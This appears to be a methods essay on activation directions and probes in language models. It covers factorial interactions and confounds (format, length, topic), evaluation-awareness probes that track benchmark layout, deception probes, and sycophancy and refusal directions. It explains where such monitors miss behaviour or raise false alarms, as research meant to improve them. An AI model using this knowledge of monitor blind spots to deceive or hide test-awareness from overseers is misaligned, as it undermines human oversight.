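A researcher who used only format 0 would report $(2, 1)$ as the direction. Suppose a monitor then scores each activation by its dot product with $(2, 1)$. In format 0 the score is 2 without the behaviour and 7 with it, so 4.5 is a sensible threshold. In format 1 the scores are 6 and 10. The interaction narrows the gap from 5 to 4, but the more serious problem is that both scores exceed the threshold. Format 1 raises the score even without the behaviour, so the monitor would give false alarms in that format even if pure insertion held exactly.

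The interaction matters for steering. Adding $(2, 1)$ to the format 1 activation without the behaviour gives $(3, 5)$, whereas the model's own activation with the behaviour is $(2, 6)$. Adding the main effect instead gives $(2.5, 5.5)$, which halves the error. Whether an error of this size would matter depends on what later layers do with the difference, which the four vectors don't show.

Removing part of a system can also have different effects in different contexts. Friston and Price describe how, after damage to the left putamen, a structure deep in the brain, activity in part of the left frontal cortex was abnormally low during reading but normal during object naming. Likewise, a model that needs a direction to answer multiple-choice questions may not need it in conversation.

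### Why addition inside the model does not guarantee additive effects

A later layer can respond to what an earlier one wrote, so the effects of behaviour and format need not add even though the residual stream is a sum. Suppose that early layers have written a contribution $b$ for the behaviour and $t$ for the format next to the question's contribution $q$. The stream then holds $q$, $q+b$, $q+t$ or $q+b+t$ in the four conditions, and the test passes exactly. The next layer reads the stream and adds some function $f$ of it. The interaction after this layer is

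$$f(q+b+t) - f(q+t) - f(q+b) + f(q)$$

This would be zero if $f$ were linear, but a language model's layers are not. For example, a unit might output nothing until its input passes 1 and then output the excess. If the question contributes 0 to its input, and the behaviour and the format contribute 1 each, the inputs in the four conditions are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The unit responds only when behaviour and format occur together, and the layer adds that response to the stream along with those of its other units.

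Attention can have the same effect, since changing the prompt can change which earlier tokens the model attends to. The normalisation step before each layer can too, because it rescales the vector to a standard size. If a long template doubles the vector's size, the next layer receives the behaviour's contribution at half its former strength.

Interactions may still be small. A smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, so two small contributions may add almost exactly. Researchers read activations without measurement noise, so they will almost never find an interaction of exactly zero. They therefore have to measure how large it is compared with the main effect, and check whether it points in the same direction for new questions.

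### What averaging leaves in

Using many questions reduces the effect of some interactions. If flattery alters the handling of each question in a different way, the changes partly cancel and only their average remains in the direction. Interactions with something that all the pairs share do not cancel. Every pair in Braun's dataset ends with the same answer format, so any interaction between the behaviour and that format contributes in the same way each time. In the invented example, pairs in format 0 give $(2, 1)$ whether there are 250 of them or 250,000.

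More precisely, if $m$ is the main effect and $d$ is the interaction, format 0 yields

$$m - \tfrac{1}{2}d = (1.5, 1.5) - (-0.5, 0.5) = (2, 1)$$

and format 1 yields $m + \tfrac{1}{2}d$. More pairs in one format cannot separate the two parts. Persona vectors use five pairs of prompts, which helps with the wording of any one prompt, but all five are system prompts, so an interaction with that way of instructing the model would remain.

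Defenders of subtraction can reply that the main effect is still a useful average. Friston and colleagues themselves recommend something close to this. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to another brain-imaging method, still calls subtraction "a useful starting point" and suggests using several control conditions to gain confidence in the result. For a model, a direction averaged over formats would predict the behaviour's effect across those formats better than a direction from one of them, as the smaller steering error in the example shows.

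However, a main effect depends on which contexts the researcher chose and how heavily each is weighted. With three prompts in format 0 for every one in format 1, the average in the example moves from $(1.5, 1.5)$ to $(1.75, 1.25)$, even though the model is the same. The main effect may also not match the effect in any context. In the inferotemporal cortex, retrieving a name had no effect without an object and a clear effect with one, so the main effect is half the clear effect, a value that occurred in neither condition.

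For monitoring, a developer who knows roughly what mix of prompts a model will receive can weight the formats to match, which gives the average a definite meaning for that use. The same average is harder to defend as the model's representation of the behaviour, because a developer with different users would get a different one. Reporting the simple effects as well takes little extra work, since a researcher who has run the pairs in several formats already has the activations and only has to average them separately for each format before combining them.

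### Evidence from language models

Comparing directions from two contexts comes close to testing pure insertion, because each direction is a simple effect and the difference between them is the interaction. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, mentioned earlier, uses a similar design. It shows that a trait's vector changes when the model is in another persona, which is evidence of an interaction between trait and persona. So for traits such as assertiveness, a vector from the default assistant does not carry over unchanged to every character the model can adopt.

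The evil directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues drew from descriptions, stories and dialogues are weaker evidence that evil's effect changes with the format, even though their cosines were below 0.5. The three kinds of prompt led to different texts, and very different shares of them passed the filter, so some of the disagreement between the directions may come from confounds or from the selection of texts. A cleaner comparison would use the same questions and trait definition in every format, and keep only the questions that passed the filter in all of them.

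Cosine similarity can also miss an interaction, because it ignores the length of the directions it compares. If a behaviour shifts activations by $(2, 1)$ in one format and $(4, 2)$ in another, the cosine is 1, even though the effect has doubled and the interaction is $(2, 1)$. A cosine can also fall below 1 when there is no interaction, because directions estimated from small samples will differ somewhat by chance. To allow for this, a researcher can randomly split the questions in one format, build a direction from each half, and compute the cosine between the two. A cosine of 0.8 between formats is good evidence of an interaction if the cosine between halves is 0.99, but poor evidence if it is 0.82.

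## Matched prompts and what else differs between them

The researcher's choice of prompts can confound a direction. If the sycophantic prompts are also longer, or most of the refused requests are about weapons, the pairs contain a confound, which is the term $k$ in the earlier sum. The average includes $k$ in full even if pure insertion holds.

### Subtracting opposite corners

The four invented activations make this concrete. Suppose a researcher collects all the examples with the behaviour in format 1 and all the examples without it in format 0. The researcher then has only two of the four cells, at opposite corners of the table, and subtracts one from the other:

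$$h_{11} - h_{00} = (2, 6) - (1, 0) = (1, 6)$$

The main effect of the behaviour was $(1.5, 1.5)$. The format's simple effects are $(0, 4)$ and $(-1, 5)$, so its main effect is $(-0.5, 4.5)$. The two main effects sum to $(1, 6)$. The interaction cancels, so a model with the same main effects and pure insertion would give the same mixture. This mixture has a cosine of about 0.81 with the behaviour effect and 0.96 with the format effect, so it is mostly a format direction, although the researcher would name it after the behaviour.

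A monitor built on $(1, 6)$ would work on the researcher's two kinds of example but fail on other combinations of behaviour and format. The researcher's examples score 1 and 38, so a threshold of 19.5 separates them easily. The monitor misses the behaviour in format 0, which scores 9, and raises a false alarm when format 1 appears without the behaviour, because that scores 25.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of $(1, 6)$. Mixing the formats helps, in proportion to how evenly the researcher mixes them. If 90% of the positive prompts and 10% of the negative ones are in format 1, the direction is the behaviour effect plus 0.8 times the format effect, or $(1.1, 5.1)$. With 60% and 40%, it is $(1.4, 2.4)$, and with equal shares the format effect cancels out.

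Testing on held-out prompts of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe that fits one fits the other, however many trials there are. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

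The truth label and the required-answer label differ only on rival trials. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. It ranked them almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe for the required answer would. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, though it had about twice as much data. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes each classified every held-out ally trial correctly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

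### Common confounds

Paired texts can differ in length as well as in the property being studied. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, examined a method that looks for social bias in attention heads, the units that work in parallel within a layer's attention step. In this method, a model answers questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. The method sorts the answers into unfair ones, which pick a group, and fair ones, which decline to, and scores every head on both sets. Declining takes many more words than picking a group. When Alam compared long answers with short ones, regardless of fairness, the resulting head scores had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the bias scores in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, so the method seemed to have found heads that respond to length.

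Alam then asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Among the brief answers, length explained 1% of the variation in the score, and the correlation with length changed sign across the four prompts in the experiment. The prompt the model received explained 64% of the variation. A strong correlation between the score and a suspected confound is therefore poor evidence that the confound is responsible, for the same reason that a strong correlation with the behaviour is poor evidence that the behaviour is responsible. The researcher has to vary length separately to find out whether it affects the score.

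The words of an answer can be a confound too. In 59 of the 60 brief answers, the unfair label coincided with the name of a social group, partly because Alam's labelling rule looks for such names. No analysis of those answers could separate bias from simply writing a word like "women". In multiple-choice pairs, the letters A and B can also be a confound, and they affect how well steering works. The main version of Jayabahu's game changes the answer letters on every trial, so no letter regularly stands for one value.

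Differences in topic are a particular concern in studies of refusal. Researchers commonly subtract the average activation over harmless instructions from the average over harmful requests, as *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) does with 450 of each. The two sets come from separate collections and differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this problem and uses a language model to label the subject of each request that called for a refusal. The largest of the 18 subject areas, violence and weapons, made up 12% of these requests, and every area occurred under several kinds of refusal. A single subject is therefore unlikely to account for the directions, but the wide range of risky subjects can still differ as a group from the wide range of ordinary ones.

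*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) compares two directions for making GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments less toxically. One was derived from loving text and the other from comments that were merely not toxic. Both reduced toxicity, but only the direction from loving text also made the continuations substantially more positive. Someone who had tried only that direction might have called it an anti-toxicity direction, although it also represented affection.

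The instruction itself can also differ between paired prompts. Persona vectors come from a model instructed to show a trait, and many deception probes come from similar pairs. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) put the same factual statement, such as one about blue whales, after each of two system prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive person. They train the probe to distinguish which prompt preceded the statement, and they leave out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true.

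Natarajan and colleagues interpret such a probe as capturing the intent to deceive. However, Jayabahu found that probes could still separate the two kinds of instruction when the inserted response stated no value and so could not be a lie. A probe can evidently succeed by detecting the instruction. The standard probe also did badly when nobody had told the model to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance, on prompts that pressure a model to contradict facts it knows. They also cite earlier work in which similar probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deception.

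Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed with spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the spontaneous condition, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but didn't instruct it to. Over the response tokens, the activation directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, with about 0.01 expected by chance. At the last prompt token, the similarities were only 0.05 and 0.01.

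Still, the two kinds of deception share something. A probe trained at the end of instructed prompts reached 89% balanced accuracy on spontaneous responses, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. A separate probe for the type of deception transferred badly, recognising only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Directions from the end of the prompt also steered the model best, despite the low cosines there, although the cosines come from layer 35 and the steering directions from layers 19 to 32. When Luikham subtracted the instructed fabrication direction, 97% of the scenarios that had produced spontaneous fabrications produced honest answers instead, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. Instructed pairs can therefore give a direction that controls spontaneous deception, but this does not show that the model represents the two kinds in the same way.

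### Being tested, or looking like a test

Format is the confound with the most direct experimental evidence. Several research groups have trained probes to detect evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. They usually take test prompts from benchmarks, which have a rigid layout, and ordinary prompts from chats, which don't. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) added the two missing combinations for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, test prompts without the benchmark layout and ordinary prompts with it.

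| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark | First user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats |

For the rewritten prompts, another model, DeepSeek-V3, sorted the ShareGPT messages by the kind of reasoning they needed, then turned the suitable ones into multiple-choice questions or word problems without adding any mention of a test. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat messages 113, so Devbunova also sampled chat messages to have nearly the same distribution of lengths as the benchmark questions, with 1,076 of each.

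The standard probe was trained on only two of the four cells, benchmark questions and casual chat messages, which differed in both format and label. A second probe was trained on all four cells, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation, using activations from layer 24.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
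|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe makes the same two errors as the invented monitor. It misses every casual evaluation prompt, and it falsely flags between 94% and 95% of deployment prompts in benchmark format at all the layers Devbunova reports, from 8 to 31. Tone did not cause the false alarms, because the probe almost never labelled chat messages rewritten in formal, academic language as evaluation. Stray answers that DeepSeek had filled in did not cause them either, because the probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites before Devbunova removed those answers.

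This half of the experiment is convincing because rewriting changes a prompt's format while keeping its source and task. A chat message rewritten with four answer options arguably looks like a test, so "evaluation" may be a sensible label for it. In that case, the probe would be a good detector of test-like text, but this wouldn't show that the model represents being tested separately from the layout of tests.

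The recovery in the right-hand column is less secure. Devbunova held out a fifth of the pooled prompts for testing, so the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The evaluation prompts all came from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and the deployment prompts all came from ShareGPT. Whether or not DeepSeek had rewritten the prompts, a probe could get these results by detecting the subjects people raise in ShareGPT chats, without detecting anything about evaluation.

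The casual evaluation prompts make this explanation more likely. They are opening lines of dialogues, without the reasoning task that makes MuTual a test, and Devbunova describes them as an approximation. They share no obvious sign of evaluation that a probe could find. They are also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the two original corners.

Devbunova also tested both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks not used to train either probe. Both probes labelled every prompt as deployment. Harmful requests may carry few signs of being a test, but the second probe perfectly classified the opening lines from MuTual, which also carry few. These results fit better with a probe that learned to identify its source datasets than with one that learned a general concept of evaluation. Holding out whole datasets of both tests and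 chats would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Matching the pairs more tightly

The obvious remedy is to write pairs that differ as little as possible, which is easy for simple properties. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 subjects in a fixed template, giving pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Both prompts have the same length, grammar and topic, so these cannot contribute to $k$. The final words still differ, so the direction may reflect the words as well as the emotions.

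Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, automate the matching for directions that steer a model from one word towards another, such as from "treasury" to "bank". They give the model two lists of clues. Both contain "money" and "finance", but one also has "teller" and the other "bonds". They discard pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens or give the answer away. Another filter requires that a probe can tell the positive lists from the negative ones in the model's activations, but lists that differ through some artefact would pass it as easily as lists that differ in meaning. About 130 of 500 candidate pairs for two words survive the filtering.

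Tight matching is also the best answer to Devbunova's criticism. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs in which both prompts contain the same task and only the framing changes, for example from "You are talking to a real user:" to "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They argue that the resulting direction is unlikely to reflect surface features because the pairs match in style, length and topic. The pairs are also separate from the test datasets, so the direction could not have been fitted to those sources. In all six models, it separated benchmark prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

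Matched pairs are an improvement over opposite corners, but the example pair still contrasts a person with a machine as well as use with testing. Matching every other word doesn't remove that contrast, and if the other pairs repeat it, the direction will include it. The pairs avoid differences in topic, style and length, but the benchmark prompts and chats in the test set have them, as Heidari and colleagues note. A direction could pick up any of these differences and still score 0.7. The score also depends on choosing the best layer. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below chance, meaning the direction usually ranked chats as more test-like than tests.

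### Correcting the direction afterwards

Instead of rewriting the pairs, a researcher can try to remove the format's contribution from the direction. The two opposite corners alone don't determine that contribution, because the vector $(1, 6)$ could be $(1.5, 1.5)$ for the behaviour plus $(-0.5, 4.5)$ for the format, or equally $(1, 0)$ plus $(0, 6)$. Any correction therefore needs further information or a further assumption.

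Mean-centring uses the model's average activation over ordinary text. Jorgensen and colleagues start from the observation that activations do not centre on zero but share a large offset. They write an activation from a text that shows the behaviour as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

where $f$ is the behaviour, $\alpha_i$ its strength in text $i$, $b$ the offset and $v_i$ everything else about the text. If the $v_i$ are independent and average to zero, the mean over many texts approaches $\alpha f + b$, with $\alpha$ the average strength. Subtracting the average over general text removes $b$. In GPT-2 XL this made a visible difference. Before centring, the words closest to the fantasy, science-fiction and sports directions were the same for all three, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, the fantasy direction was closest to "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

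The assumption about $v_i$ excludes confounds by definition. If every text with the behaviour is also long, length does not average to zero, so it remains part of the direction. Mean-centring has no effect for contrastive pairs, because both sides contain the offset and the subtraction already removes it.

Counterbalanced subtraction removes a chosen feature by subtracting a second set of texts that contains it. ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, describes the average over sports stories as sports + stories + offset, and the average over stories on many themes as stories + offset. The difference should be sports alone. After this subtraction, the closest words changed from a mixture including "swirling" and "clenched" to "applause", "cheering" and "scoreboard". (The post presents this as anecdotal evidence.)

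This works only if the second set contains the unwanted feature at the same strength and nothing else that matters. For example, ojorgensen points out that subtracting "Hate" to make the love-minus-hate vector removes the offset but also adds a second feature, less hate, unless love and hate are exact opposites inside the model. The researcher must also know what the confound is to choose the texts.

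Contrastive Covariance Steering does not need the confound's name. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, collect activations for several concepts and compute the mean for each. They start from the target's mean minus the average of all these means, $\mu_t - \mu_G$, then filter it. For each concept $c$ with $n_c$ activations, they measure how far those activations spread around the common centre:

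$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_i (h_{c,i} - \mu_G)(h_{c,i} - \mu_G)^\top, \qquad A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|\mathcal{N}_t|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{N}_t} S_c$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_t$ is the set of other concepts and $r$ sets how heavily their spread counts. The leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are the axes along which the target spreads most compared with the others. The method keeps only the part of $\mu_t - \mu_G$ that lies along those axes.

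Xenos and colleagues tested this by planting a confound. For ten concepts, they built one dataset with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% of the examples came from one of five topic groups. Without the filter, the skewed topics cut the steering score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306, and the direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic. With the filter, the score fell by 12%, to 0.543, and the cosine was 0.071. The method came close to the 0.583 that a researcher who knew the confound could get by removing the topic direction by hand.

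The method assumes that the other concepts vary along the confound at least as much as the target does. For example, with $r = 1$, if the mean squared activation along a topic axis is 9 for the target and averages 16 for the other concepts, the axis has a value of −7 and the method tends to drop it. If warmth appears only in the sycophantic examples, its axis might have 9 for the target and 1 for the others, which gives a value of 8, so the method keeps it as part of sycophancy. The method may also drop a genuine part of the behaviour if other concepts share it. The planted topic was a favourable case, since many concepts vary in topic.

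Researchers can also split a direction into parts after computing it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a difference of means that mixed scientific studies, immune signalling and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. On average, the separate parts steered the model more consistently than the whole. But researchers still have to decide which part represents the behaviour, and an axis for warmth would look as coherent as an axis for sycophancy.

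### Behaviours without a minimal pair

Some targets have no natural opposite to subtract. Wang and colleagues note that a request can be refused or answered, but the word "bank" has no such pair of responses. Jorgensen and colleagues make a similar point about story genres such as fantasy. They instead subtract an average over general text, which leaves in everything that fantasy stories share, including the fact that they are stories.

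For other behaviours, such as deception, a researcher can't hold the prompt fixed and change only whether the model is about to deceive, because the activations at the end of a prompt depend entirely on the prompt. Jayabahu had this problem when trying to separate the wording of an instruction from its effect. Prompts with closely matched wording produced less deception, about 56–59% of rival trials compared with 80.5%, so either the wording or the behaviour could explain the different probe results. A researcher can keep the prompt fixed by sampling several answers to it and comparing the honest ones with the deceptive ones. But the answers then differ in wording, which affects any activations recorded while the model writes them.

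Evaluation is the extreme case. A model's activations are the same whether a tester or a user sends it exactly the same text, so no two prompts can differ only in whether the model is being tested. Prompts written to contrast testing with ordinary use differ in signs of a test, such as four answer options or the word "evaluator", and a direction built from them describes the model's response to those signs.

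## When one behaviour label covers several processes

Even if the two sides of every pair differed only in sycophancy, the average activation difference might still mix several processes. People use the word "sycophancy" for flattering someone, agreeing with a false claim, and giving up a neutral position when the other person objects. A model might produce each of these in a different way. Anyone who treats the average as one representation assumes that the word names one process inside the model. Treating a truthfulness or refusal direction this way requires the same assumption.

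Better matching can remove a confound such as length, but it can't remove these components, because they belong to the behaviour as people use the word. A researcher who took flattery out of the pairs would get a direction for a narrower behaviour. In the earlier sum, the behaviour's contribution $b$ would itself be an average. If a share $p$ of the pairs shows one kind of sycophancy, which contributes $b_1$, and the rest show another, which contributes $b_2$, then without confounds or noise

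$$v = p\,b_1 + (1-p)\,b_2$$

If $b_1 = (2, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 2)$, equal shares of the two kinds of pair give the direction $(1, 1)$, 45 degrees from both. If nine pairs in ten are of the first kind, the direction is $(1.8, 0.2)$, only about 6 degrees from $b_1$. Two researchers could therefore both write flawless pairs for sycophancy and still get quite different directions if they mix the two kinds in different proportions.

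### True statements with and without "not"

Researchers noticed this problem early with truth. Probes that had learned to tell true from false affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", failed on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". Polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) is not a confound here, because both sides of each training pair are affirmative. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by crossing truth with polarity. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, repeats the design and writes the directions as

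$$t_A = \overline{AT} - \overline{AF}, \quad t_N = \overline{NT} - \overline{NF}, \quad t_G \propto t_A + t_N, \quad t_P \propto t_A - t_N$$

$\overline{AT}$ is the mean activation for affirmative true statements, $\overline{NF}$ the mean for negated false ones, and so on. In factorial terms, $t_A$ and $t_N$ are the simple effects of truth, $t_G$ points along the main effect of truth, and $t_P$ points along the interaction between truth and negation. Researchers call $t_P$ the polarity direction. Activity along it is high for both true affirmative statements and false negated ones, so it does not simply track the word "not".

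In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found a cosine of −0.415 between $t_A$ and $t_N$. A direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it ranked the negated statements mostly in reverse. The general direction $t_G$ had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

The result also depends on how the researcher combines the two kinds of pair. Averaging them equally cancels the interaction and gives $t_G$. Vicidomini instead looked for the axis along which the differences were largest, ignoring their sign, and got one with a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$. The interaction dominates this axis because the cosine between the two kinds of difference is negative, and when two vectors of equal length are more than 90 degrees apart, their difference is longer than their sum. A truth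 detector built on this axis would score true statements above false ones for one kind of statement and below them for the other.

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in Gemma and LLaMA models. A classifier they built from both directions detected a model's own lies in 52 realistic scenarios with about 94% accuracy. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, the response to a question about $t_G$ included the concession that it might be a combination of other features, since nobody can test every change in the data.

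Later work showed that the two-dimensional pattern depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ about 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked false negated statements above true ones at layers 4 to 10, but ranked them correctly in the middle layers. For simple facts, the model therefore seems to move from two truth directions towards one over successive layers, and layer 12 shows only an intermediate stage of that change.

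Poulis and colleagues found less overlap between the truth of sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and the truth of simple facts. Probes could detect the truth of sums only in later layers than for simple facts, and probes trained on sums transferred poorly to facts. When the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, probes trained on sums transferred almost perfectly to simple facts. The model may therefore use a more general representation of correctness when the prompt calls for a judgement. Probes also did badly on statements that required counting how many of five cities were in a country, but this is weaker evidence of a separate kind of truth. Even probes trained on those statements reached an AUROC of only about 0.75, so the model may not have worked out the answers.

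### Agreeing, praising and giving way

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separated agreement with a user's false claim from agreement with a true one. For example, a user might make a false claim by writing "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" before asking for the answer. The researchers used arithmetic and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim.

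| | Model's answer is true | Model's answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

They also independently varied whether the response praised the user, and computed a difference of means for each of the three behaviours. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both, with cosines below 0.2 throughout.

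Steering also separated the behaviours. Averaged over layers, the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, while the larger of its effects on the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points, and the larger of its effects on the other two was 7.9 points. On harder questions about common misconceptions, which were not filtered for what the model knew, the sycophantic-agreement direction still changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour.

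These results rule out a single direction for all three behaviours. They are less decisive about whether the model has two kinds of agreement, because the two kinds also differ in whether the answer is true. Suppose that the model has one agreement component $a$ and one truth component $t$, at right angles to each other, and adds or subtracts each of them. Genuine agreement is then $a + t$, sycophantic agreement $a - t$, and the two kinds of disagreement $-a + t$ and $-a - t$. If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives directions proportional to $a + t$ and $a - t$. Their cosine is

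$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert t\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert t\rVert^2}$$

This value is 1 when the truth component is absent and falls to 0 as the truth component becomes as long as the agreement component. A model that first represents agreement and later computes whether the answer is true would therefore show much the same fall from 0.99 to 0.07.

The selective steering also fits this account. Adding $a - t$ makes the model more inclined both to agree and to give a false answer. Both effects push towards repeating the user's claim when it is false, but they push in opposite directions when it is true, so the answer may not change. "Sycophantic agreement" could therefore be ordinary agreement combined with a false answer, with no separate process. This objection does not apply to the praise result, because the researchers varied praise separately from the truth of the claim.

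The number of directions a label covers also depends on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared two kinds of sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the assistant corrects a false claim, then accepts it after the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, the assistant starts out neutral and ends by endorsing the user's opinion. They drew the pushback from the same ten phrases in both cases. Each dataset had 500 sycophantic and 500 other conversations, balanced for average length.

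The logic comes from double dissociation in cognitive science, where researchers infer that two processes are distinct if each can fail while the other stays intact. The equivalent in a language model is a probe or steering direction that works on one kind of sycophancy but not the other. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
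| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Half of each | Factual | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Half of each | Opinion | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The steering directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, the factual direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points, and the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59. With the directions swapped, the changes were 11 and 19 points, so the effects were only partly separate. Baez and colleagues warn that the weaker steering of factual sycophancy in Llama may come from accidental features of the dataset, which could also have lowered the cosine similarity. Still, similar conversations produced nearly the same direction for both kinds of sycophancy in Gemma and two distinct directions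 in Llama, so a researcher cannot determine how many processes a label covers from the label alone.

### Judging a request harmful and declining it

A refusal direction built from harmful and harmless requests mixes two differences: whether the request is harmful and whether the model declines it. Someone who wants to isolate only the act of declining would call harmfulness a confound, but many people think refusal includes both recognising that a request is harmful and then declining it. According to Zhao, Huang and colleagues in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), researchers often assume that the refusal direction also represents harmfulness, and use it to predict whether a request is harmful.

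In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without reversing the model's interpretation of the request. Even without steering, a model may refuse an instruction it interprets as harmless, so a monitor that used the refusal direction to detect harmful requests could raise a false alarm. The more recent *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

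A model's judgement of a request is hard to establish while the model is being steered to refuse. One test in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asks the model to reply "No" or "Certainly". According to a reply in a forum discussion of the paper, a model steered towards refusal without the request for those words sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes still answers something like "No". A "No" may therefore be a refusal to answer, which makes it weak evidence of the model's judgement. The effect of the harmfulness direction is easier to interpret because it changes how the model treats a harmless request.

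### Splitting a direction with a sparse autoencoder

In the cases so far, the researchers had to guess the components before they could build a contrast for each. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* tries to find the components automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input from a few active units. Its form here is

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)$$

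The input $x$ is a difference between two activations, and $f(x)$ gives the strength of each unit. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and $\sigma$ keeps only the strongest units. Each unit has its own vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the network rebuilds the input by adding these vectors, each multiplied by its unit's strength. Sparse autoencoders for a model's ordinary activations usually have more units than the activation has dimensions. This one has only 16, with about four active at a time, because the researchers expected a single dataset to contain few concepts.

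To get the differences, they matched each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from a batch of negative texts. They then steered a model with each of the 16 vectors and had another model describe what changed.

The method assumes that every difference is a sum of positive multiples of a few fixed vectors, and that different examples contain different vectors. Suppose that flattery contributes $(2, 0)$ and agreement $(0, 2)$. If some examples contain only flattery and others only agreement, the network needs two vectors to reproduce the differences. If every sycophantic answer contains both in equal measure, every difference is $(2, 2)$, and one vector is enough. The network can then reproduce the differences without separating the two processes, even if they are distinct inside the model.

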